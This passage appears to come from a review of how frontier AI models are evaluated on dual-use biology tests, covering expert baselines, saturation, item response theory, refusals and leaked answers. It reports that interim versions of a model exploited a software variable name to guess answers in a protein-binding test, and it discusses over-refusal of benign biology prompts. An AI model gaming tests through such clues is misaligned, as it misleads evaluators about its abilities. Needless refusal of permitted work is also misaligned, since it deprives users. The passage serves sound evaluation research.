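*K-Bench* describes the choice as trading a clean answer key for fidelity to real scientific work. The most similar benchmark is BenchBench-Protocol, from the software company Benchling, whose tasks come from changes that scientists made to published protocols. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has also moved to open-ended answers in more realistic settings.

Using unpublished protocols makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. FutureHouse's questions concern widely available protocols, so a model might spot an error by comparing the altered text with a version it remembers, which is a narrower skill than diagnosis. In TroubleshootingBench, the correct version of the protocol is not online, and where the scientists changed published steps, remembering the published version may mislead the model.

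Access to tools can matter as much as the choice of model. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports results on ProtocolQA2, a later version of the protocol questions. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.0%, while the paper's system, ProtoPilot, scored 63.2%. Tools improved results for every model family in the comparison. These scores are higher than OpenAI's on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, but because the questions are different, the scores don't show that the models would pass OpenAI's threshold.

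### From routine methods to rare expertise

SecureBio has built three more question tests around VCT. None of them is public, according to *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe's (2026) account of SecureBio's work.

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on methods that an expert panel considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Both are text only and use VCT's all-or-nothing format.

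World-Class Biology tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its 96 questions are based on 46 research scenarios and require free written answers. Markers use a rubric that lists what an answer must contain and which scientific errors it must not. The questions cover troubleshooting and other skills, such as designing experiments and making inferences from one species to another.

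A revised VCT, released in July 2026, has 279 questions. Experts averaged 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions.

In the next table, the figures for open-weight models come from Reflection's comparison of 13 such models, including its own Beam. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are the strongest that SecureBio obtained with any version of the model, and those for Astra exclude questions that it refused to answer.

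| Test | Experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Mean 22.1% | – | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Revised VCT | Mean 21.1% (text only) | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (text only) | – | 57.7% |
| Molecular Biology | Median below 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 60.0% | – |
| Human Pathogen | Median below 31% | Beam, 61.0% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | Mean below 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 68.3% | 61.6% |

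According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of the knowledge tests then in use. Open-weight models score close to Sol on most of these tests. On the Human Pathogen test, even the weakest of Reflection's 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the experts' median, and the top five were within one point of each other. The widest gap between open-weight models and Sol, about 20 points, is on World-Class Biology. Part of that gap may come from the grading, because Reflection used a jury of three open-weight models to grade these answers.

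Sol scored about 8 points higher on the Human Pathogen test than on the test of routine methods, and Beam scored 12.5 points higher, although experts found the two tests about equally hard. The questions differ in more than subject, so these results don't show that models know more about dangerous pathogens than about everyday techniques. But they are evidence against the hope that models would be markedly weaker on the more sensitive subject.

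Small differences between models' scores are again uncertain. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's testing, Astra did better than earlier models on VCT, about as well as Sol on the Human Pathogen test and 6 points worse on World-Class Biology. A drop of that size may have little to do with ability, because the model version, the software around it and the treatment of refusals can all shift a score by several points. SecureBio measured 53.2% on World-Class Biology for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, while OpenAI later reported 59.7% for the model.

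### How few experts set the baselines

Every claim that a model has outperformed experts depends on which experts took the test and how many. The expert baseline comes from 36 people for VCT, 19 for ProtocolQA Open-Ended, and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI doesn't give a number in its description of the Tacit Knowledge test. It says the 80% baseline comes from treating the most common expert response to each question as correct, so it is unclear whether 80% is the score of the experts' pooled answers or how often individual experts agreed with those answers.

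The number of experts matters most for a threshold at the 80th percentile, because it depends on a few people near the top. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile lies close to the score of the third best, whose ability could vary greatly depending on which 12 took part. If evaluators drew 12 experts at random from a large population, the third best would rank between the 56th and the 93rd percentile of that population nine times out of ten. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench might therefore represent a slightly above-average expert or an outstanding one.

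For VCT, the 80th percentile lies near the eighth best of 36 experts, and the same calculation gives a narrower but still wide range, from the 67th to the 88th percentile. The calculation also makes the baselines look more reliable than they are, because it assumes random sampling, while evaluators recruit experts who are willing and available. Those experts may differ from others in ways the calculation does not capture.

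OpenAI's threshold for VCT is also weak because it compares scores from different sets of questions. The company took the score of the expert at the 78th percentile, 30.8%, and rounded it to 31% as an estimate of the 80th. Each expert had answered only questions in their own speciality, whereas a model takes the whole test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, which is above the threshold, but it ranked at only the 75th percentile when SecureBio compared it with the experts on the same questions. SecureBio's method is fairer because it matches the questions. Current models exceed OpenAI's threshold by more than 20 points, so the choice of method does not change the verdict for them.

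Matched questions have their own drawback because some experts answer very few. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. A biologist with a 14% chance of answering each question correctly would still score at least 50% on two questions about a quarter of the time, so one such result is almost no evidence that the expert knows more than the model.

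The published reference points for SecureBio's newer tests are also imprecise. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives them as SecureBio supplied them. For example, it reports that 33% on the Molecular Biology test is above the median score of the experts who took it, so the median could be anywhere below 33%.

None of this makes it likely that models are worse than experts on VCT or the Human Pathogen test, where they score about twice as high or higher. It matters more for OpenAI's other tests. Sol exceeded the TroubleshootingBench threshold by 11.6 points and missed the ProtocolQA threshold by 10.5. A different dozen or so experts could have made either gap considerably larger or smaller, or perhaps closed it.

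### Can a written question measure tacit knowledge?

Experts have to write tacit knowledge down to turn it into a question and an answer key, so the tests can cover only the part they can put into words. The tests miss the somatic part, as Ho and Berg found of text-based tests in general.

Images slightly widen the range of skills these tests can measure, because scientists often have to judge by eye how an experiment is going. More than two-thirds of the original VCT questions include an image. But a photograph chosen by an expert is easier to interpret than a bench full of equipment, and several of the newer tests have no images.

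Better evidence supports the more modest claim that the tests measure know-how a beginner could not easily look up. Non-experts with web access could not answer the VCT questions that remained in the test. OpenAI wrote its Tacit Knowledge questions so that answering them would require contacting a paper's authors, knowing people in the field or having done the work.

These precautions show that a person would have trouble finding the answers, but not that the answers were missing from the models' training text. SecureBio believes that models have pieced together knowledge from scattered remarks in papers, online forums and patents. On this view, much of what seemed tacit to an individual scientist was already written down, but spread too thinly for anyone to collect. The distinction may not matter much for assessing risk, because a beginner who couldn't find this knowledge in books or through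 search engines can now get it from a model.

OpenAI's results give this view some support. Sol's score was about 81% of the experts' threshold on ProtocolQA, where the protocols are public, and about 132% of it on TroubleshootingBench, where they are private. If models depended on remembering published protocols, the opposite pattern would be expected. One explanation is that the same kinds of mistake recur in many procedures, so what a model has learned from other texts helps it with an unfamiliar protocol. Another is that the private protocols put the human experts at a disadvantage, because every laboratory has its own habits and the twelve experts had never worked in this way. The small baselines make it hard to choose between these explanations.

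In these questions, an expert has also already done part of the troubleshooting by noticing that something went wrong, deciding which details matter and describing them in the right terms. Someone who has never baked, for example, may not think to mention the temperature of the kitchen, and without that detail even an excellent adviser may give the wrong answer.

SecureBio anticipates a version of this objection, that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise, and partly agrees. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring people to the point where they get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. This reply is persuasive about background knowledge, which a patient beginner can acquire by reading. It is weaker about observation, because recognising what is unusual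 about a result may itself take practice. A model could partly compensate by asking the beginner questions, but these tests give it everything in a single description and do not measure whether it would ask.

The tests also do not measure whether a person could carry out the advice. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that scores on VCT and the Molecular Biology test do not show whether a model improves anyone's work in a laboratory. OpenAI says that laboratory studies may change the conclusions it draws from its four tests. Mueller and Donoughe, leaders of SecureBio, write that how the scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

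## How scores reach their ceilings and what single questions still show

Scores on biology tests rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then levelled off well below 100% on several tests. A flat score may mean that models have stopped improving or that the test can no longer detect their improvement. Researchers can't tell which from an overall percentage, so some now study how models do on single questions.

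### The record from 2022 to 2026

In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran eight biology tests on 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Justen ran each test ten times per model, because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. The tests included the biology questions from MMLU and WMDP, the text-only part of VCT, and the biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

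The best score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Several models matched or beat experts on GPQA biology, WMDP biology and a set of questions on planning DNA cloning. Scores levelled off well below 100% on three of the easier tests: MMLU biology, WMDP biology and PubMedQA, which asks about the abstracts of medical papers. Justen suspected errors in the tests themselves.

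Language models can easily beat the experts on WMDP. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports an expert baseline of 60.5% on the biology questions. Zephyr-7B, the small open model that Li and colleagues used to test unlearning in 2024, had already scored 65.5%. This is probably because the questions cover many topics, while a human specialist knows only a few of them very well.

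In 2026 the easier and harder tests behaved even more differently. On WMDP biology, the two Grok models scored about 90%, and chance could explain the difference between them. On VCT, the best scores SecureBio measured kept rising, from 43.8% for o3 in 2025 to 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra in September, not counting questions it refused.

SecureBio also publishes a dashboard covering more than three years of models from nine companies, which it intends to use to spot saturation. The dashboard shows models passing the expert baselines and continuing to improve. In December 2025, however, SecureBio's Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". Ho and Berg concluded in their review for Epoch AI that all the publicly described biology benchmarks had rapidly saturated, including some designed to capture practical laboratory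 skills. These claims are hard to reconcile with the continued improvement on the dashboard unless "saturated" sometimes means that models have overtaken the experts. VCT scores, for example, had plenty of room to rise.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition of saturation, which requires the best models to be both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, into a number that anyone can compute from a leaderboard. Let s₁ be the score of the best model, s₅ the score of the fifth best, and n the number of questions. The calculation has three steps:

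SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²).

SE estimates how far apart the two scores could be by chance. R compares the actual gap with that estimate, and S converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. If the five models are almost tied, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

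The usual formula for the standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and their tiny standard errors would make them look unsaturated whatever the scores. The choice has a large effect on small tests. If the top five models score between 40% and 50% on a test with 156 questions, using √n treats the test as though it had about 12 questions and gives an S of 0.78, which is high saturation. Using n gives an S of 0.04, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n across their whole collection, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them kept their category. The index is therefore better for ranking tests than for deciding whether a particular test is saturated.

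The index also provides little information about the second half of the definition. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most tests, so the index uses the best observed score instead. Five models tied at 50% get the same high value as five models tied at 95%. Evaluators need other evidence to tell whether the tied models have reached the test's ceiling or have stalled below it.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller SE and a lower S for the same gap. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a modest trend that could be due to chance.

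Two common precautions against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with secret questions were as saturated as public ones, although only four in the collection had secret questions. Tests that require written answers were as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and this comparison is stronger because it covers 31 benchmarks against 28. Moving to written answers, as several troubleshooting tests have done, may make a test more realistic without delaying saturation. Tests put together by experts seemed less saturated than others of a similar age.

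### Why a ceiling can lie below 100%

If the answer key to a 100-question benchmark is wrong on six questions, a model that knows every correct answer will score 94. If eight more questions have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, the model will lose about four more points and score about 90. A model that scores 97 on this benchmark has probably seen the answer key.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes some ways multiple-choice questions go wrong. In one, the question asks about all cases but the keyed answer holds only for some. In another, the answer depends on trivia that nobody could work out from the question. The paper compared its sample of MMLU questions with MMLU-Redux, a version that experts had checked by hand. The experts had marked nine of the 373 shared questions (2.4%) as flawed.

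The error rate varies widely by subject. Gema and colleagues (2024), who created MMLU-Redux, reported in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 57% of the virology questions they checked contained errors. Li and colleagues used the same virology set to measure how much harmless knowledge a model lost through unlearning, and its score fell 30 points. Errors in the key can't explain the fall, because the key was the same before and after, but they make both scores unreliable estimates of the share of basic virology the model knew.

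Finding the flawed questions is slow. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* tried to find them automatically from the probabilities that models assign to the options, and its signals found between two and four of the nine flawed questions. A simpler check is to look for questions on which the strongest models all choose the same "wrong" answer. A model that scores 90% on WMDP biology misses about 127 questions. If the leading models miss mostly the same ones and agree on the alternative answer, an expert should check the answer key before anyone concludes that the models lack the knowledge.

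All-or-nothing scoring lowers the ceiling further. On a VCT question with six statements, one mistaken entry in the answer key makes a perfect answer count as wrong. If 2% of entries were wrong at random, the ceiling for six-statement questions would be 0.98⁶, or 89%. If 5% were wrong, it would be 74%. Individual virologists often disagree with the VCT key, so the true ceiling could be noticeably below 100%, but nobody has published an estimate.

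Refusals also limit scores. GPT-6 Astra declined 16 of the 60 questions in OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test, so it could not have scored above 73% however much it knew. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% on the same test when refusals were marked wrong and 83.8% when they counted as correct.

### How much of a score is luck

Even if the answer key is perfect and the model refuses no questions, its score depends on which questions the writers happened to include. For a score of p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that.

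GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1% on the 60 Tacit Knowledge questions, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the result is consistent with an underlying ability anywhere from 75% to 93%. OpenAI's threshold of 80% is well inside that range. A model passes with 48 correct answers, and Terra averaged between 50 and 51. OpenAI had earlier reported 81.67% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is 49 correct answers, one more than it needed to pass. The test would need about 300 questions to reduce the margin to the 4 points that separate Terra from the threshold.

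For GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 48.0% on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, the same formula gives a margin of about 8 points. That is too small, because each protocol has three questions, and a model that misunderstands the protocol may get all three wrong. If ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions about the same protocol, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 2ρ). It is 9.3 points when ρ is 0.2, 11.1 when ρ is 0.5, and 13.6 when ρ is 1, which is the margin for a test of 52 independent questions. Sol beat the threshold of 36.4% by 11.6 points, which is more than the margin unless ρ is above about 0.6. This comparison treats the threshold as exact, although it is based on only 12 experts.

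An evaluator who has the individual results does not have to guess ρ. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) recommends clustered bootstrapping for estimating accuracy. For TroubleshootingBench, the evaluator would draw 52 protocols at random from the test's 52, allowing repeats and keeping each protocol's three questions together, then calculate the score. Repeating this thousands of times would produce a spread of scores that shows how much the choice of protocols matters. The same paper finds that models' sensitivity to small changes in a question can bias accuracy estimates up or down. Resampling the questions in their original wording would not reveal this bias.

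Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't reduce this kind of uncertainty. SecureBio ran the pre-release GPT-5.5 at least ten times on each of its tests and published scores with margins so small that they can only describe variation between runs. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the number of questions, which slightly overstates the margin for an average of many runs.

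| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 score and SecureBio's margin | Margin from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 52.0% ± 0.3 | ± 5.5 |
| Molecular Biology | 200 | 56.2% ± 0.5 | ± 6.9 |
| Human Pathogen | 100 | 64.7% ± 0.2 | ± 9.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 53.2% ± 0.6 | ± 10.0 |

SecureBio's margins of error cover only how the model's score might vary if it took exactly the same test again. Drawing a conclusion about virology in general requires the larger margins.

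These calculations help interpret a puzzling result from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 did worse than the older GPT-5.5 on both the Tacit Knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggested that both tests might be saturated and that the differences might be noise.

Chance could plausibly explain both leads. If we treat the two models' results as independent, GPT-5.5 would have needed about 95% on the Tacit Knowledge test, or 59% on TroubleshootingBench, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question would detect smaller differences, because they took the same test and an unusually hard question hurts both. If their results differed on 30 of the 156 TroubleshootingBench questions, with each succeeding on some that the other failed, the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points instead of 11, and chance could still explain a 5-point lead.

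Saturation is a reasonable explanation for the scores on the Tacit Knowledge test, but a weak one for those on TroubleshootingBench. On the Tacit Knowledge test, with refusals counted as correct, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 83.8% and the best GPT-5.6 model scored 84.1%. That looks like a plateau, and a ceiling not far above it would be unsurprising in a four-option test with an answer key based on expert consensus. On TroubleshootingBench, Sol and Astra both scored about 48%. If that were saturation, bad answer keys or an overly strict grader would have to make about half the questions impossible to get right, which would be surprising because independent experts reviewed the questions. The test is more likely to have stagnated, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms.

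In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that two of the three tests on which Astra passed the threshold may be saturated and that it was considering retiring them. If TroubleshootingBench is one of the two, OpenAI would be retiring a test that uses unpublished protocols and that models still fail half of. An expert audit of the questions that every model fails would show whether those questions are valid, and so whether scores can still rise above 48%.

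### What a single question can reveal

Two models with the same percentage may have earned it in different ways, one by answering the easy questions and the other by answering some of the hard ones. Item response theory, the statistical method behind graduate admissions tests such as the GRE, uses this information. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

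P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. On a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of which model gave it.

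Researchers cannot observe θ, a or b directly, so they estimate them from a large grid that records which models answered which questions correctly. A computer finds the values that make the recorded answers most probable. A question with a wrong answer key tends to stand out because strong models fail it more often than weak ones, which makes its estimated discrimination negative.

The formula also gives the amount of information a question provides about a test-taker's ability:

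I = a² × P × (1 − P).

| Chance of a correct answer | P(1 − P) | Information compared with a 50% question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |

A question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time therefore carries about a fifth of the information of one it answers correctly half the time. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 100 questions at 50% and a discrimination of 1, the standard error is 0.20. With 100 questions at 95%, it is 0.46, and reaching 0.20 again would take 526 questions. The test is saturated for the newest models because most of its questions now give little information about their ability. The table is symmetric, so a question that a model answers correctly 5% of the time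 is as uninformative as one at 95%.

The two-parameter form assumes that a very weak test-taker has almost no chance of answering correctly. That suits VCT, where guessing rarely succeeds, but not WMDP, where it succeeds a quarter of the time. For multiple-choice tests, statisticians often add a third parameter for the guessing rate.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show that much of a test can be redundant. They gave 192 language models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, covering behaviors such as refusing harmful requests and telling the truth. Three broad abilities accounted for 77% of the variation between models. They then built a 25-question test for each ability, together using less than 2% of the original questions. The short tests gave estimates within about 5% of a standard deviation of those from the full set. An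 adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, needed only about ten questions to recover the ranking on several individual benchmarks.

Short tests can miss differences between models of similar ability. Rivera and colleagues compared 41 pairs of models that were too close in estimated ability for a 40-question test to separate, yet the two models in a pair differed on a median of 1,052 questions. These differences hardly matter for a general ranking, but they could matter a great deal for hazardous knowledge, since two models of equal ability might help with different stages of the same project.

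A test may also measure more than one ability. Ai2, an American non-profit AI institute, developed BenchMIRT, a method for estimating which abilities each question draws on. In one safety benchmark, the harmful prompts mostly reflected safety, while the harmless ones, included to catch models that refuse too much, were more closely tied to general reasoning. Averaging scores across both kinds of prompt hides this difference. A virology test that mixes written questions with photographs could have a similar problem, because a model might improve only at reading images.

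The approach works for whole tests as well as single questions. SecureBio's dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as an Epoch AI index that places about 40 benchmarks on one scale. When models score near the maximum on an old test, harder tests can still distinguish between them.

### RAND's analysis of dual-use biology tests

In August 2026, the American research institute RAND published *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, in which Ellison, Lee and colleagues apply item response theory to dual-use biology. They wanted to learn what the results could show about new AI capabilities. They combined the statistical model with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, so that they could say what kind of task was difficult as well as how difficult it was.

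They found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

An overall score could easily hide such a pattern. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, on which both an old and a new model score 99%, and 20 hard ones, on which the old model scores 20% and the new one 60%. The total rises from 83% to 91%, which looks like a test nearing its ceiling, but the new model answers three times as many hard questions correctly. If those questions cover the steps on which novices usually fail, this improvement matters much more than the modest rise in the total suggests.

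Part of the finding was almost inevitable, because when models already answer nearly all the easy questions correctly, any further gains have to come from the hard ones. It is more interesting that Ellison and colleagues connect these gains to tasks that theory links to risk, since progress on obscure trivia or badly written questions would mean little. The strength of that conclusion depends on the theory, because the models' answers can show that a task is hard but not that it is an obstacle to an attacker.

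A task may also be harder or easier for models than for people. A model might struggle to judge from a photograph whether dough has risen enough, which an apprentice baker can do at a glance, yet easily recall an obscure fact about yeast that the apprentice would never find. Progress at judging the dough would then look impressive on the scale but add nothing to what the apprentice can already do.

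The scale has no unit outside the test. If a new model's ability is one point higher than its predecessor's, the formula gives its chance of answering each question in the set correctly, but not how many more beginners would succeed with its help or whether they could obtain the materials and equipment. To connect measured ability to beginners' success, researchers would need to run the same trial with models of different ability and see whether people did better with the stronger ones.

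Evaluators should not discard a question just because it no longer helps to rank models. If every current model can solve a problem that used to stop beginners, the results still show that a beginner could now get the answer from any of them.

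## Refusals, leaked answers and limited effort

In statistics on single questions, a wrong answer counts as a sign that the model lacked the knowledge. But a model may also fail because it refused to answer, had too little time or had the wrong tools, and it may pass because the answer had leaked. Some of the resulting measurement errors are larger than the differences between one generation of models and the next.

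### Why models refuse test questions

Developers train models to decline requests that could help someone cause harm, and many also run separate filters that block such requests. Questions about hazardous knowledge resemble these requests, so a test of knowledge can end up measuring safeguards instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking and two earlier models beat the 80% expert baseline on the Tacit Knowledge test only if refusals counted as correct. Counting them as correct raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's score from 65% to 83.8%, which implies that it declined about 11 of the 60 questions.

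SecureBio encountered much higher refusal rates when it compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with older models. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the Human Pathogen test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the Molecular Biology test and more than 90% of the Human Pathogen test. Both models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen questions they answered, but Opus 4 answered fewer than ten of the 100. With so few answers, its score could shift by 30 points in either direction depending on which questions it happened to answer.

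How often a model refuses depends heavily on the company that provides it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about designing proteins. The prompts came in sets of three, which described the same kind of task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use protein. Refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy in similar terms, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models use a few standard refusal messages rather than reasoning case by case. If refusals count as failures, a model's rank on a knowledge benchmark therefore depends partly on its provider's policies.

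The paper's main argument is that refusal rates also misrank models on safety. It measures how well a model tells risky requests from harmless ones with

J = (refusal rate on dual-use prompts) − (refusal rate on benign prompts).

A model that refuses every prompt has a J of 0, as does one that refuses none. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, about 95% of all prompts. Since a third of the prompts were benign, it must have refused at least 85% of those, so its J cannot be much above 0.15. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J, 0.79.

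Evaluators also need to know where a refusal came from, because switching off a filter does not remove refusals the model learned in training. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separated the two sources by recording whether the model's provider had blocked a request before any added safeguard could act. On legitimate biology questions, the provider blocked 33.1% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of those to Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. An outsider testing the Claude models through the ordinary service could therefore get no answer to about a third of the questions in a harmless biology test. After OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, the model refused none of the VCT questions and 4.9% of those in World-Class Biology.

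### Three ways to handle a refusal

Let c be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and r the share it refuses. If the model had answered everything, its score would have satisfied

c ≤ score ≤ c + r.

Counting refusals as failures gives the lower bound, c, and counting them as successes gives the upper bound, c + r. The bounds differ by the refusal rate, r, so evaluators learn almost nothing from a model that refuses 90% of a test. SecureBio often reports a figure in between, c / (1 − r), which is the score on the questions the model answered. This estimate assumes that the refused questions were as hard as the rest, which may be wrong if the model refuses the most specialised ones.

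The next table applies all three to OpenAI's results. The column for answered questions follows from the other figures.

| Model and test | Refused | Refusals as failures | Answered questions only | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, Tacit Knowledge | 18.8% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Tacit Knowledge | 26.7% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, TroubleshootingBench | 15.0% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |
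| GPT-6 Astra, VCT | 7.3% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 4.0% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

Only on the Tacit Knowledge test does the treatment of refusals decide whether Astra passes OpenAI's threshold.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because it would rather overstate a dangerous ability than miss one. This is reasonable for deciding on safeguards but misleading for tracking progress, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra's adjusted score on TroubleshootingBench is 63.5%, compared with 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributes such jumps mostly to Astra's safety training.

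The way refusals are scored can reverse a ranking. On the World-Class Biology questions each model answered, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the test. If refusals count as failures, its score falls to about 48% and GPT-5.5's falls to about 51%.

Partial answers make all of these figures less reliable. In RefusalBench, 15.8% of all responses addressed the task but left out substantial parts of it, with explicit caveats. In a knowledge test, a grader might mark such an answer wrong without recording a refusal, and then even c + r would be too low. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a computer-based task yet submitted work that earned partial credit, so excluding every response that contains a refusal would discard evidence of ability.

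Testing a helpful-only model, which has no trained refusals, avoids most of this guesswork. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and reports when its access was inadequate. Only the developer can supply such a model, so outsiders without its cooperation have only the bounds.

A helpful-only model does not give a true upper bound either. OpenAI tested both versions of Astra on predicting how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35, where 1 is a perfect prediction. On a test about interactions between viruses and host cells, the helpful-only model did slightly better, 0.45 against 0.42. The two versions differ in training, so either may be stronger on a given task. Running both and reporting the higher score, as OpenAI did on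 the protein test, is a sensible precaution.

### Leaked answers

Contamination raises a score most when the model knows least. Suppose a model would answer a share p of the questions correctly on its own, and has memorised the answers to a random share f of them. Its score is then

p + f(1 − p).

If a fifth of the answers have leaked and a model has memorised them, a score that would have been 20% becomes 36%, 50% becomes 60%, and 90% becomes 92%. The leak raises every score and shrinks the gap between the weakest and strongest of these models from 70 points to 56, which can make a test look closer to saturation than it is. Researchers can use item response theory to detect this, because a model that has memorised answers will get some very hard questions right while getting easier ones wrong.

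The clearest published case of leaked answers among the tests of GPT-6 Astra comes from cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one from the public record. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

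The evidence in biology is more indirect. The ProtocolQA questions have been public since 2024, so current models may well have been trained on them, but Astra still answered fewer than half correctly. A model that had memorised the solutions could have answered correctly even after OpenAI replaced multiple choice with written answers, so wholesale memorisation is unlikely, although a few leaked answers could have gone unnoticed. For WMDP, Li and colleagues' private biology questions would allow a more direct check. If current models did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination would be a likely reason. Li and colleagues compared the two sets when they released the benchmark, but that comparison can't show what leaked afterwards.

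Clues can also leak from the test software. In one OpenAI test, the model received five candidate proteins and had to find which ones would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some interim versions of Astra worked it out because the name of a software variable contained "single_true". With that clue, a model could guess correctly one time in five. The version of the test OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 allowed four attempts, so guessing would have succeeded on 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the tasks, well above the 30% threshold. The final models all scored far below that threshold (Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0%), but the leak contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

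One defence against leaked answers is a canary, a long random string of characters that the makers of a test put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from memory, it was almost certainly trained on the files. Filtering works only if developers do the search, and it misses copies of the questions posted online without the string. A model that cannot complete the string may still have been trained on the questions.

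Private question sets give stronger protection against leaked answers, and OpenAI describes its unpublished Tacit Knowledge questions as uncontaminated. A model may still answer a private question from memory, however, if the question concerns a published result. OpenAI's newest biology tests use unpublished experimental results, which could not have been in any model's training data. One test involves mutations in a protein so well studied that some results were already public, though, so OpenAI kept the best-known mutations out of the scored part.

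When a test is secret, outside reviewers can't check the answer key, repeat the test or judge whether the questions are fair. OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench because it may be near saturation, but the test is unpublished, so no outsider can check whether the questions that models still fail are hard or broken. Because the grading software for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in web browsers' code, is public, OpenAI was able to correct it. OpenAI found that the software could not always trace a flaw to its cause, which artificially capped scores. It improved the grading and reported the change to the test's maintainers.

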